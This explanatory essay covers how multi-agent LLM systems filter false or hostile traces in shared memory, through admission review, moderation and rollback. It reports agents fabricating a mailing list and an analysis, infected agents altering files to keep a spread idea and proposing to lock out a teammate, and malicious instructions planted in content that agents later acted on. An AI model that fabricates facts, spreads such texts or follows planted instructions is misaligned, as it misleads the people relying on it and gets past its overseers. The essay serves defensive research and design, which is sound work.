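# Peer review, moderation and rollback as filters of bad information shared among AI agents

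## What a shared store of traces is and what it means to filter one

AI agents are programs, today mostly built around language models, that work through a task in many steps with little human help. They search, write files, run code and send messages. When several agents work on related things, they usually have a shared store where they can leave material for each other, such as a wiki, a common memory, a code repository or a message board. A trace is anything an agent leaves there that another agent may later read and act on. Filtering a shared store means deciding which traces other agents get to read and what to do about a trace that turns out to be bad.

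Suppose six agents are organising a public event, and one of them writes into the shared memory that a library has agreed to host 100 people, when no library has. The other five read the note while doing their own jobs. One puts the library's address on the poster, another orders chairs, and the agent that was still looking for venues stops looking. All five are acting normally, but by the evening the claim appears in six places, and it will look well supported to a newcomer who checks it.

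That case is invented, but a similar one happened in the AI Village, a project in which several agents, each with its own computer, pursue a common goal and talk in a group chat. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, made up a mailing list of 93 people and told another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file with that name, and created an empty one. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, while several humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to recover. The project's staff blamed both o3, for inventing more than the others did, and the other agents, for tending to take things at face value and write the new "facts" into their memories.

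Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, measured this readiness to believe. They ran teams of six agents that shared a memory, then put a question to another agent that could consult only that memory. When the memory held one false belief on the matter and no true one, the agent asserted the falsehood in 97 to 99% of trials, depending on the model. When nothing had been admitted to the memory, the agent declined to answer every time, so the models weren't simply guessing. This is a harsh test, because the agent had no other source to check a claim against, while many real agents can search or calculate for themselves.

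### Coordination through marks

Agents read each other's traces because coordinating this way takes very little effort. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this mechanism stigmergy in 1959, after observing how termites repair a nest. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) describes how the termites at first wander more or less at random and drop mud here and there. A deposit prompts other termites to add mud in the same place, and the small heaps grow into columns that meet in arches. No termite needs a plan or an order from another termite. Ants do something similar with scent. An ant returning from food leaves a trail, and the ants that follow it to the food strengthen it on their way home.

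Heylighen's general definition of stigmergy covers more than insects. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II* (2016) defines it as coordination in which the trace that one action leaves in a medium prompts a later action, and counts people's edits to Wikipedia as a case. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) lists the four components of his account: an agent, a medium, a trace, and a rule that links the trace to what an agent does on finding it. A filter changes what the medium holds. One could also change the rule, by making agents slower to act on the traces they find.

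Language-model agents can coordinate by leaving text in a shared store, much as termites coordinate by depositing mud. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, set 16 agents to write a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) with a shared code repository and no coordinator. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file named after it, and any other agent that tried to claim the same task had to pick a different one. Agents can also coordinate this way without knowing that other agents are present. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave two agents one half each of a calculation and a shared store that the prompt described as part of the agent's own workspace. Both agents reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one implementation of the experiment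 and 47 of 50 in another. When the researchers made the stores private but kept the same interface, the count fell to zero in both implementations.

In his essay *Stigmergy*, Heylighen argues that such systems tend to correct their own errors. When he spots a mistake on a Wikipedia page, he fixes it, and later readers fix his mistakes. But a reader who spots a mistake knows something that isn't on the page, and the same seems to be true of agents. In one run that Abrahamsson and colleagues logged, an agent opened an entry called "eighth_term", found the number 77, noted that it was incorrect and submitted its own answer, 52. It could do that because its own task included the number sequence, so it could work out the eighth term. The question-answering agent in Li and colleagues' experiment had no such information.

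The 77 was the right answer to a different agent's sequence. That agent had saved it under the same name, overwriting the 52. A trace that is correct for the agent that wrote it can be wrong for another agent that reads it, and a reviewer who asks only whether the trace is correct may not notice.

### Memes and selection

Unlike termite mud, a trace in language can be false, and its readers can repeat it. A meme is an idea that spreads because those who take it up pass it on. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word in 1976 by analogy with the gene. Many traces aren't memes. Agents used the text files in Carlini's repository and then deleted them, without anyone repeating their contents. The 93-person list was a meme for about four days. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a trace is a meme. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) found that agents writing on a public wiki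 converged on common formats within a day. He first interpreted this as agents picking up the formats from one another, but withdrew that interpretation.

Li and colleagues tested this more directly by switching off their agents' access to the common memory while still admitting everything the agents wrote. In teams of Claude Opus 5 agents, the number of claims per run fell from 8.3 to 2.2, so roughly three quarters of the claims had followed from reading the store. The number of false claims that entered barely changed, from 28 to 27 over 60 runs. The false claims had come from the agents' source material, and copying had added agreement to them. (Teams of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, showed no such copying.) The experiment does not settle what seems the most important question, whether the extra agreement would get more false claims past a filter that counts supporters.

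Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that deciding what a shared memory keeps is a form of selection. Agents produce candidate memories, and some process decides which ones become shared. Cuadros and colleagues call a memory heritable, in an operational sense, once it lasts long enough for an agent to reload it, influences behaviour, and can be passed to other agents or later versions of the system.

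Cuadros and colleagues distinguish four ways of selecting which entries persist. With no screening, anything plausible enough persists. Selection by tests or metrics works well for what they can measure and poorly for things like judgement and honesty. People can also write principles for a program to enforce, but anything the principles omit gets through. Finally, a person or governing body can approve each entry, which is slow and introduces the approver's own bias. Cuadros and colleagues decline to rank these methods, and they point out that a system whose designers never chose one still has one implicit in its defaults.

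Their evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. It comes from 12 recorded events in one running system. Three false entries stayed in that system's automatic memory file until an audit found them, and nobody counted the file's total entries. Even after the operator introduced formal review, an agent fabricated an analysis of a source it hadn't read. So the selection view is probably more useful for asking who decides what persists than for showing which regime works. It does help explain a risk of unscreened stores, which is that they keep whatever agents repeat, and agents can repeat a claim for reasons other than its truth. The AI Village agents who spent four days on a list that didn't exist also ignored a real picture that one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had emailed to them all.

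### Where a group can step in

A group has three opportunities to stop a bad trace, and they differ in how much has already happened by then.

| When the group acts | Name | Outcomes open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before other agents can read the trace | Admission review | Admit it, ask for evidence, keep it private, or reach no decision |
| Once they can read it | Moderation | Leave it, label it, hide it, or withdraw it |
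| Once they may have built on it | Rollback | Withdraw it together with what rests on it, or return the whole store to an earlier state |

Li and colleagues' reviewers choose among the four outcomes in the top row, and only admission changes the store. Asking for evidence lets the writer return with a source. Keeping a trace private lets the writer go on using it without the others seeing it, which is often sensible for a hunch. Carlini's project used an automated form of admission review. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic tests and stricter enforcement to block changes that broke existing code.

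Moderation is at a disadvantage because some agents may have read the trace before a moderator acts. The moderator can label the trace, which leaves it readable but adds a warning. Hiding it keeps it in the store but out of the agents' search results, and a moderator can restore it later. Withdrawing it takes it out of use altogether. Some stores also let traces fade with age, as an ant trail does, without a moderator.

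Rollback deals with the chairs and posters that agents ordered because of the false note about the library. Deleting the note leaves those orders in place. To find them, the group needs provenance, a record of who wrote each trace and which sources and earlier traces it rests on. Cuadros and colleagues want the correction to supersede the bad entry while the old version stays on record, so that the system retains the fact that the entry failed.

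The timing of a filter matters because harm accumulates as agents read. Li and colleagues measure damage as the number of reads their question-answering agent makes while a false belief is available to it. Admission review can in principle keep that number at zero. A moderator can only stop it from growing, and may fail to do so if readers have already copied the claim into their own memories. The humans in the AI Village repeated their correction several times, but the agents kept searching.

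### Two ways of being wrong

A filter makes a false admission when it lets in a bad trace, and a false rejection when it keeps out or removes a good one. In an invented example, agents propose 1,000 traces, 800 true and 200 false. One reviewer judges each trace before publication and is right 70% of the time, whether the trace is true or false.

| | Reviewer admits | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
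| True traces | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| False traces | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of admitted traces that are good, here 560 out of 620, or 90.3%. Recall is the share of good traces that the filter admits, here 560 out of 800, or 70%. Without a reviewer, precision would have been 80% and recall 100%, so the reviewer raises precision by about ten points and lowers recall by thirty. Of the 380 rejected traces, 240 (63%) are good, so the group loses about 1.7 good traces for every bad one the reviewer stops.

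How good a bargain that is depends heavily on how much rubbish comes in. If only 20 of the 1,000 traces were false, the same reviewer would stop 14 of them and throw away 294 true ones to do it. If 500 were false, the reviewer would stop 350 and lose 150. The general formula, with *g* for the share of proposed traces that are good, *t* for the share of good traces admitted (the recall) and *f* for the share of bad traces admitted, is

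precision = *gt* / (*gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*).

Precision rises above *g*, the level with no filter, only if *t* is larger than *f*. Some real filters fail this condition. One rule that Li and colleagues tested admitted a claim only if two sources supported it after near-duplicates were removed. On their Qwen teams, it admitted 30.6% of the false claims and 12.7% of the true ones. Applied to the invented 1,000 traces, those rates would give a precision of about 62%, well below the 80% from admitting everything. The rule still reduced damage to 29% of the unfiltered level, mostly because it admitted so few claims, true or false.

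In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) report precision, recall and the false-promotion rate for filters on agent memory. They also report what they call review burden, the amount of uncertainty that a filter passes on to humans. The invented reviewer admits 30% of the false traces, and false traces make up 9.7% of what the reviewer admits. Either figure could loosely be called the error rate, so it's worth checking which one an author means.

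The example also assumes that each trace comes up only once, but agents repeat themselves. If a false claim comes up in ten different wordings and the reviewer judges each independently, with a 30% chance of wrongly accepting it, there is a 97% chance that at least one version gets through. Something like this happened in Li and colleagues' Llama teams, which proposed over seven false claims per run when every claim was admissible. A majority vote over cited sources admitted only 10.8% of the false claims, but the damage was still 98% of the unfiltered level, because one admitted copy is enough to expose the same readers.

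Adding reviewers is the natural remedy, but a vote among them can be better or worse than individual judgement. Suppose the group adds four reviewers that run on the same model as the one in the example and read the same text. In the worst case, all five make the same mistakes, and the group unanimously admits the same 60 false traces and rejects the same 240 true ones. The filter's designer therefore has to work out how a group can reject traces that each member would accept, and how many good traces it will lose by doing so.

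## What single agents accept and when an unassisted group corrects them

Agents in a group without a filter can rely only on their own judgement and what they tell each other. How well this works depends on what is wrong with the trace. A shared store can contain a misread figure, an invented reference and a command to delete files, and a check that catches one may miss the other two.

### Kinds of bad trace

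| Kind | Invented example | Check that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An agent misreads a table and notes the wrong total | Redo the work, or compare the note with the original |
| Invented source | A note cites a document that doesn't exist | Open the source and see whether it supports the claim |
| Repetition that looks like confirmation | Five notes repeat one agent's guess | Follow the notes back and count separate origins |
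| Planted falsehood | An outsider leaves a false claim where agents will find it | Look for evidence that the outsider couldn't have written |
| Embedded instruction | A web page that an agent copied into its notes contains a command to agents | Ask who is entitled to give the command |
| Self-propagating idea | A text combines a belief with a request to spread it | Look for the request |

Honest errors are probably the most common kind of bad information, since nobody has to intend them. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways false information can enter, including web searches, an agent's misreading of its material and claims the model made up. It also cites a digital forensics case in which an examiner interpreted file timestamps based on an unsupported assumption about Windows 10's default settings. Most of the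 language models that saw the interpretation confirmed it, although they knew enough to object. Agents may also confirm each other's conclusions without examining the reasons behind them.

Asking for evidence can expose an honest error, because the writer may look for the source and find that there isn't one. It works less well against a planted falsehood, because a manipulated agent can supply false evidence when a reviewer asks for it. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes experiments from 2024 in which manipulated agents generated evidence for false claims, and the whole community eventually absorbed the claims.

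Instructions and self-propagating ideas pose a different problem because they needn't be false. A fact-checker will find nothing wrong with "Send the log to this address", which is neither true nor false, or with a text that invites agents to care about whales and tell their colleagues. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes self-spreading texts passing among 30 simulated assistants through shared documents, though each model had only one run in each simulated world, so the results are descriptive.

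### Ideas that spread themselves

The whale text is a real case. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a similar text to test whether an idea could take over a team of agents that had other work to do. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal whose carriers act in ways that spread it. It is therefore a meme, and it may also change its carriers' other behavior.

Six agents worked on a coding project that the researchers had split into a queue of small tasks. The agents shared a workspace, could send each other private messages, and each kept a memory file. One of the six had the idea in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads first) from the start and could only send messages. Each agent ran for 30 turns. At the end, the researchers told the other five that their context was about to be wiped and gave them a last turn to write down what mattered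 to them. Another model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, for a file that clearly advocated the idea, counted as an infection.

This measure is strict, so an agent that spent the whole run on the idea but wrote nothing about it would count as uninfected. DeepSeek V3.2 did not write to its memory in the runs on AI welfare, which the researchers attribute mainly to limited ability, so its low score there is weak evidence of resistance.

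Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones. The two benign ideas, the welfare of whales and the moral standing of AI systems, spread fairly generally across the models. The two harmful ideas were one country's dominance over the world and AI's dominance over humans. The idea of AI dominance took hold among DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash agents, but not among GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. The other models may have resisted partly because the researchers had fitted the harmful texts to Gemini 3 Flash.

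In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents started writing code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. In a run with the AI-dominance text, Gemini agents abandoned the project and altered files so that the idea would persist. Seriously harmful actions were rare. Only one of 20 trials had an agent that went as far as sending commands to the cloud service it was running on.

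Infected agents also discussed what to do about teammates who hadn't converted. In one exchange, an agent declared a teammate hostile and proposed locking it out of the code. This is a bad sign for relying on a group to police itself, because the converted agents were policing the others.

The shape of the network made a large difference to whether the idea spread. In one arrangement, the carrier could message all five teammates. In the other, it could message only one, who could message the rest, so the carrier had to convert that teammate, who then had to convert the others. The second step usually failed. This might be a reason to let few agents write to everyone, although that restriction would slow the spread of good traces too. A shared store removes this protection because every reader can get a trace from it directly.

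Papadopoulos and colleagues studied longer chains in a separate experiment with pairs of agents. An infected agent and a fresh one exchanged messages for up to ten turns each. The researchers then wiped the context of both and left only their files. If the fresh agent had caught the idea, they paired it with another fresh agent. Some of the texts called for an action, such as leaving an advertisement in a file or running an unknown install script.

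How often an agent infected the next one depended heavily on where it had saved the text. Each agent could edit a file that was loaded into its system prompt whenever it woke up. Agents that had saved the text there infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved it in an ordinary file, mostly because they never brought it up. Papadopoulos and colleagues' rule of thumb is that an idea passed on with probability *p* per meeting tends to spread exponentially once each carrier meets more than 1/*p* fresh agents. That takes two meetings per carrier at 55% and about six at 17%. So a filter should probably be strictest about whatever agents load automatically.

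Some ideas changed as agents reworded them. After passing through several agents, one text about AI systems' dependence on American technology had become a protocol about the Linux infrastructure the agents ran on. Ideas could lose their original content this way and still spread as well as before. A moderator who searched for the original wording could easily miss the later versions.

More capable models were not reliably more resistant. GPT-5.4 had been immune to the AI-dominance text in the coding team, but in the pairs it was about as susceptible to the action texts as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the action texts entirely. In one transcript, a Sonnet agent that started up with the text already in its own file declined to spread it and called it a worm.

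### A short warning

The most effective defence was one paragraph that the researchers added to the fresh agent's standing instructions. It warned that some other agents carried mind viruses, that a request to do something and pass it on was the sign of one, and that the agent should not comply with such requests. The action texts then stopped spreading completely, and in many cases the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to rewrite its own file.

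The researchers then tried more than 150 new texts against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had the warning, and none spread beyond the first agent it reached. A few agents carried out the action but refused to pass the text on. This evidence is strong, but it comes from the pairs, not the six-agent team, and the deliberate attempt to beat the warning covered only one model. Papadopoulos and colleagues also acknowledge that somebody might design a subtler text, or one that persuades an agent to ignore its instructions altogether.

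The warning seems to work because every text that spread well contained an explicit request to spread it, and an agent can recognise such a request without knowing anything about whales or install scripts. The warning would probably have done nothing about the AI Village's imaginary mailing list, which came with no request to pass it on. It could also make agents refuse to relay legitimate messages such as "The test server is down, tell the others", which has the form the warning describes. A designer would want to know how often this happens.

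Self-propagating ideas seem to have spread little outside the laboratory so far. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found roughly 2,000 attempts to spread such ideas, by about 400 accounts. Hardly any showed signs of passing from agent to agent. The most prominent attempt resembled a movement, but seven accounts posting in sync had written most of it, and activity died away when they stopped. In a local copy of the site that the researchers built, their own texts spread through posts only with the help of a conventional computer virus. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the texts' effect.

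### Honest teams with a false passage

In Becker and colleagues' experiment, three agents running on the same model discussed a question and gave an answer. Depending on the team, between zero and three of the agents had received the same short false passage as "extra information", with no hint that it might be wrong. No agent was trying to spread false information. The questions tested common sense, moral judgement and factual knowledge. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download.

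For every team that discussed the task, the researchers also collected three answers from the same model without discussion, with the same number of false passages among them, and took the majority answer. The difference between the two results is the effect of discussion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the nine combinations of model and task, with the discussing teams also deciding by vote.

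| Misinformed agents | GLM, moral judgement: vote only | GLM, moral judgement: discussion | Llama, common sense: vote only | Llama, common sense: discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 89 | 88 | 85 | 83 |
| 1 of 3 | 85 | 78 | 82 | 74 |
| 2 of 3 | 39 | 60 | 66 | 59 |
| 3 of 3 | 20 | 44 | 59 | 52 |

Summaries of this study differ on whether groups correct an error or absorb it, and the results for groups with one misinformed agent can support either reading. On moral judgement, a single GLM agent that had read the false passage was right 23% of the time under comparable instructions. A group of three that included one such agent was right 85% of the time when its members voted without discussion, and discussion lowered that to 78%. The group still did much better than the single agent, probably because the two members who had not read the passage could outvote the third.

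Across the wider set of comparisons, discussion was never significantly better than the plain vote when one of the three agents was misinformed, and on moral judgement it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points. When two or three agents were misinformed, discussion usually helped. GLM and GPT-OSS teams gained on every task, by up to 24 points when they decided by vote. Llama teams gained on moral judgement, gained on factual questions only when all three agents were misinformed, and lost on common sense (see the table). When no agent was misinformed, discussion made no clear difference in 16 of 18 comparisons.

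Doing better than the vote is a small achievement when every agent has read the same falsehood. For every model and task, a fully misinformed team still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had read nothing.

Becker and colleagues also followed the answers turn by turn in teams with one misinformed member. On moral judgement, the share of uninformed agents holding the wrong answer rose from 16% in the first turn to between 26 and 31% in the third, depending on the model. Among the misinformed agents it fell from 53–64% to 31–47%. If one takes the middle of each range, about 30% of all the agents were wrong at the start and 32% at the end. So the discussion moved errors around without removing them, and it moved them towards the two members whose votes had been protecting the group. (The first turn is not quite a "before", because the second and third speakers had already read what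 the first one wrote.)

Uninformed agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent at the start switched to its answer less often than they switched to the answer of another uninformed agent they disagreed with, even though the misinformed agent had a passage to argue from. It influenced the group by disagreeing much more often and by sometimes speaking last. Others adopted its answer in at most 17% of cases when it spoke first, and in 24 to 62% when it spoke last. Some teams took the last speaker's answer instead of voting. On moral judgement, those teams scored 15 to 20 points lower with one misinformed member than they did with a plain vote.

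Uninformed majorities also tended to win without convincing most of the misinformed agents. In teams of five, only 10 to 36% of the misinformed agents that started out wrong finished with the right answer. This matters for a shared store because a team may return a correct answer while one member still holds the false belief, and that member can later write it into the store.

One of two simple remedies the researchers tried was a sentence in every agent's instructions saying that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents were misinformed, this raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true. The recovery was partial and well short of what the mind-virus warning achieved. An agent told to doubt a claim still needs to know enough to reject it,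 which is harder than recognizing a chain message and refusing it.

The other remedy was a verifier, an extra agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers and never raised accuracy. Becker and colleagues blame the timing, since the agents had already stated their solutions.

These numbers describe a severe case, because the researchers kept only the questions whose false passages two judge models had rated as misleading. On two of the three tasks, the discarded passages did only a seventh to a third as much damage to a single agent. Each team's members also all ran on the same model, so they started with much the same knowledge. Still, the comparison with a plain vote seems fair. The vote also used far fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), roughly 1,000 to 5,000 per question against 10,000 to 50,000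 for a discussion.

### Agents that warn others and carry on

Noticing a bad trace may not be enough to protect agents from it. A short Techno-Science news summary describes an experiment with eight small virtual worlds that ran for 16 days, each with ten agents that could use tools, talk to each other and keep memories. The researchers hid malicious instructions in content, introduced false information, and exposed agents' private memories to others. None of the worlds withstood all three attacks.

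Some agents recognised that content was dangerous and warned their neighbours, but kept interacting with it. Some of the malicious instructions ended up in agents' memories. In one case, agents had stored a malicious address, and one of them opened it again about 46 hours later. The false information took effect faster, and in every affected world some agents acted on it or published it before checking it.

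The summary doesn't name the researchers or the models, and it gives no rates, so "some agents" could mean two or thirty of the 80. The researchers also built the worlds to expose weaknesses. The experiment therefore shows that agents can keep using something while a warning about it circulates, but not how often this happens.

A possible explanation is that the warning and the address were stored in different places. In the mind-virus experiment, the warning was in a file that loaded every time the agent woke up, so the agent had it whenever it faced the danger. A warning that one agent sends another is an ordinary message, and two days later the recipient may no longer have it in view, even though its memory still supplies the address. Someone who inspected the virtual world an hour after the attack might have wrongly concluded that the agents had dealt with it. *Security Considerations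 for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar danger in general terms, in which an attacker plants instructions early in a shared session memory and they have no effect until a later agent triggers them.

### When discussion is enough

Discussion alone seems able to filter out a false claim when enough group members know something relevant that they didn't get from the trace, and at least one of them presents a rival claim to the others.

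Even the fully misinformed teams gained from talking, presumably because training still gave some members independent knowledge of the right answer. In teams with one misinformed member, that member stated the intended wrong answer in the first turn only 30 to 64% of the time. But training can help only with things that were in the training data. That wouldn't include whether a particular library has agreed to host an event, so a team whose members had all read the false note about it would have no independent knowledge with which to correct it.

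The evidence for the rival claim is more indirect. On the common-sense questions, Becker and colleagues also gave some agents a true passage. One agent with a true passage improved its team's results by 48 to 81% as much as three did, while one agent with a false passage did only 25 to 28% as much damage as three did. The advantage was smaller on factual questions, and GLM teams didn't show it there. The verifier's failure may also support the claim. Its instructions told it to list doubtful claims and not to propose an answer, so it gave the other agents a reason to hesitate but no alternative to adopt. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the agents that repeated a lone false memory almost every time had no competing claim to read.

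Both conditions get harder to meet the longer a trace stays in a shared store. Becker and colleagues fixed the number of misinformed agents in advance, but in a shared store that number grows with every agent that reads and believes a false note. For GLM on moral judgement, a plain vote was right 85% of the time with one misinformed agent and 39% with two. If agents read the note before discussing it, the informed agents may no longer be a majority when the discussion starts.

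## Reviewing a trace before others can read it

In admission review, the reviewer may be another agent, a person or a fixed rule in a program. The reviewer has only the information the writer submits and whatever it can look up, and how well it decides depends largely on how much information that is.

### From proposal to decision

Suppose an agent in the invented library case proposes to store the claim "The library has agreed to host 100 people on Saturday" and cites three pieces of support for it.

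| Support | What it contains | What its writer had read |
|---|---|---|
| Planning note | "Library OK for 100 on Saturday" | An email from the library |
| Budget file | "Venue hire: nothing, we have the hall" | The planning note |
| Draft poster | The library's address and the date | The budget file |

The right-hand column shows where the supporting documents came from. Without it, the reviewer would see only three documents that agree. *MemGuard* (2026), a design for governing agents' memory, gives a format for such a record. Each memory includes its supporting passage, the status of its source, a signature for spotting duplicates and links to memories that contradict it. It also has a state, such as provisional or active. By default, agents' searches return only active memories and summaries, so a provisional memory can await review without anyone acting on it.

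It matters who fills in this record. Li and colleagues told the agents in their experiment to cite their sources and declare any shared memory a claim relied on. In unfiltered teams running on Llama-3.1-8B, 735 proposed claims were false. Following up the citations and declarations, and searching for exact copies of the false text, would have exposed at most 176 of them. A store can log what each agent reads without the agent's cooperation, but the log shows only that the agent opened a memory, not that its next claim came from that memory.

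The reviewer then looks for duplicates of the claim and for duplicates among its supports. The three supports here share hardly any words, so the reviewer has to trace them back rather than compare their wording. The poster rests on the budget, the budget on the note, and the note on the email, so they have a single origin. In this step, which Li and colleagues call lineage collapse, the reviewer groups supports that share a parent or derive from one another, then counts the groups.

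Counting dependent sources separately can make the risk of error look much smaller than it is. Suppose 80% of proposed claims are true, and a source supports a true claim 70% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. The odds that a claim is true start at 4 to 1, and each independent support multiplies them by 70/30. One support raises the probability from 80% to 90%, while three independent ones would raise it to 98%. A reviewer who counted the note, the budget and the poster separately would put the risk of error at about 2% when it was nearly 10%.

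Someone still has to read the email to check that it supports the claim. A genuine email may not support it, for example if the sender only thanks the organisers for their enquiry, mentions that the hall seats 100 and promises an answer about Saturday.

Even a claim that matches its source can be false. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), which describes a filter for a single agent's memory, defines contamination as the share of stored facts that are incorrect when compared with the context they came from. By that measure, an error copied accurately from a document doesn't count as contamination. A source can also go out of date. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent that reuses a stored fact is in effect claiming that the fact is still true, and that memory systems typically don't flag a retracted result or a superseded measurement. A reviewer can record a date after which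 somebody should check the claim again.

In the library case, the reviewer should ask for evidence, because one message to the library would settle the matter. If the writer had merely guessed that the library would agree, the reviewer could have kept the note private. If a second email had reported that the hall was closed on Saturday, the reviewer might have abstained until someone found out which email was right. And if the email had contained a clear yes, the reviewer should have admitted the claim, even though it had only one origin.

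### Eight filters on the same teams

Most real filters skip some of these steps. Li and colleagues built the Correlated Promotion Benchmark to test what happens when they do. Each run had six agents and six rounds. In every round, the agents received any documents meant for them, read the shared memory and proposed one-sentence claims with their sources. A filter chose one of the four outcomes for each claim without knowing whether it was true, and other agents could read an admitted claim from the next round on. All the documents were fictional (about the new head of a county board, for example), so the researchers knew which claims were true and which documents copied which. The teams ran on Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B or Claude Opus 5, with 100 configurations for each model.

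In 60 of the configurations, agents received facts that others might confirm, contradict or need later. In the other 40, one agent received two documents at once, and the second either copied the first, reworded it or confirmed it independently.

Two of the eight filters were endpoints, one admitting everything and the other nothing. The "majority vote" admitted a claim if at least one cited source supported it and nothing in view contradicted it. Another filter used a language model as a judge that gave a one-word answer. The source-type rule required fresh support from an authoritative kind of document, such as an official register, and no contradiction. The remaining three checked for independent support. One required two sources after removing near-duplicates, one estimated statistically which sources were copying, and one, from Qi, Xu and Li's *When Not to Write Memory*, sent suspiciously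 similar support for further review. These three made identical decisions on all the models except Claude, so the table shows only the two-source rule. The figures are percentages, with the range across the four models. The last two columns describe the answers of an agent that could consult only the shared memory.

| Filter | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False answers | Correct answers |
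|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100 | 100 | 32–47 | 65–77 |
| Majority vote | 11–100 | 10–96 | 34–45 | 62–77 |
| Language-model judge | 33–100 | 32–100 | 19–45 | 40–78 |
| Two independent sources | 12–31 | 5–13 | 11–18 | 17 |
| Source-type rule | 12–16 | 13–48 | 6–9 | 58–65 |

The source-type rule seems to have worked best. It cut false answers to a fraction of their unfiltered level and kept most of the correct ones. In the Llama teams, false answers fell from 47% to 7%, while correct answers fell only from 68% to 65%. The rule did this even though it admitted 13.7% of the false claims and 13.3% of the true ones, so by that measure it wasn't selecting for truth. This is probably because the Llama agents often repeat claims, and rejecting most copies of a true claim does little harm if one gets through. When agents repeat themselves, it is safer to judge a filter by what readers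 end up believing than by the share of claims it admits.

More worryingly, all 35 false claims that the rule admitted across the four models came from the 40 runs, out of 400, in which the researchers had labelled a reworded copy of the falsehood as a register document. The 12 to 16% figure therefore mostly reflects how often the researchers included a mislabelled document, and it would probably be higher in a system that lets writers label their own sources. The rule also admitted nothing in the scenarios that had no official document, so it would be of little use to a team whose knowledge comes mainly from emails and web pages.

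The rules that checked for independent support rejected true claims more firmly than false ones on every model. In the 60 configurations with ordinary scenarios, they admitted no claims, true or false, although documents held by two different agents supported some of the true ones. They admitted true claims only where a single agent had received both the claim and an independent confirmation. This is probably because the rules judged each proposal by the sources it cited, and an agent can't cite a document it hasn't seen. A reviewer that gathered the evidence for a claim from the whole team before counting it might do considerably better.

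The two-source rule's check for duplicates rejected every word-for-word copy of a falsehood, but when the copy was reworded, the rule admitted the falsehood in 72% of runs.

The judge's usefulness depended on the model. Qwen and Gemma admitted nearly everything. Llama and Claude each cut readers' exposure to false claims by about half, but Claude was so cautious that correct answers also fell from 73% to 40%. With Llama as the judge, 78% of answers were correct and 22% were false, both better than with no filter. The judges could not explain their decisions or look anything up, so these results are little evidence of how a judge that can do research would perform.

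Li and colleagues also tested two published systems. Mem0, a memory layer already in use, merges duplicates as it writes. In the Llama teams it merged 86% of the admitted claims, but 60 of 100 runs still ended with a false belief in memory, compared with 63 without Mem0. A-MemGuard checks whether a claim is consistent with its cited sources and with related memories. It rejected none of the false claims on Qwen and Claude, 1% on Gemma and 18% on Llama, because the false claims generally came with a source that supported them. On Claude it also withheld about a third of the true claims.

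The agent's answer also depends on what else is in the memory. It almost always repeated a falsehood that nothing else in the memory contradicted. When the memory also held one competing true claim, the agent gave only the false value in 15% of trials and both values in another 29%. All the trials with a competing true claim came from one type of scenario, in which an official document later confirmed one side. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer shouldn't reject a claim merely because it contradicts something already in the memory.

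The researchers also tested filters separately on 400 fixed cases built largely from public fact-checking data. Two simple statistical models, trained on similar cases, chose the right outcome about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best hand-written rule and 41 to 48% for language-model judges. An outcome counted as right if it matched a standard that required two independent sources, so the trained models had partly learned that standard.

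These results show how each kind of filter fails better than they show how often it would fail in practice. The scenarios are fictional, many of the comparisons rest on ten runs per model, and Li and colleagues report the live results without significance tests. A language model also graded the claims as true or false, though it agreed with one author's blind labels on 87% of a sample of 120. The filters never checked a claim again after the first decision, and although the store allowed corrections, none of the 1,695 false claims admitted was ever corrected.

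### Independent and still wrong

If rewording is the weak point, a better detector of copies might help. Li and colleagues tested the limit of this approach by giving the two-source rule the true record of which document derived from which, something no real filter could count on having. In runs with Qwen and Claude, this version rejected every copy, reworded or not. When the second document was an independent confirmation, it admitted the claim in 90% of runs if the claim was true and 95% if it was false.

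Perfect copy detection shows a reviewer how many separate origins a claim has, but separate origins can be wrong in the same way. Two visitors may each count the chairs in the library hall and both miss the stack in the cupboard. The detector also refused true claims that had only one origin, as any rule requiring two sources must. A signed confirmation from the library would fail that rule on its own, even though it would be the best possible evidence.

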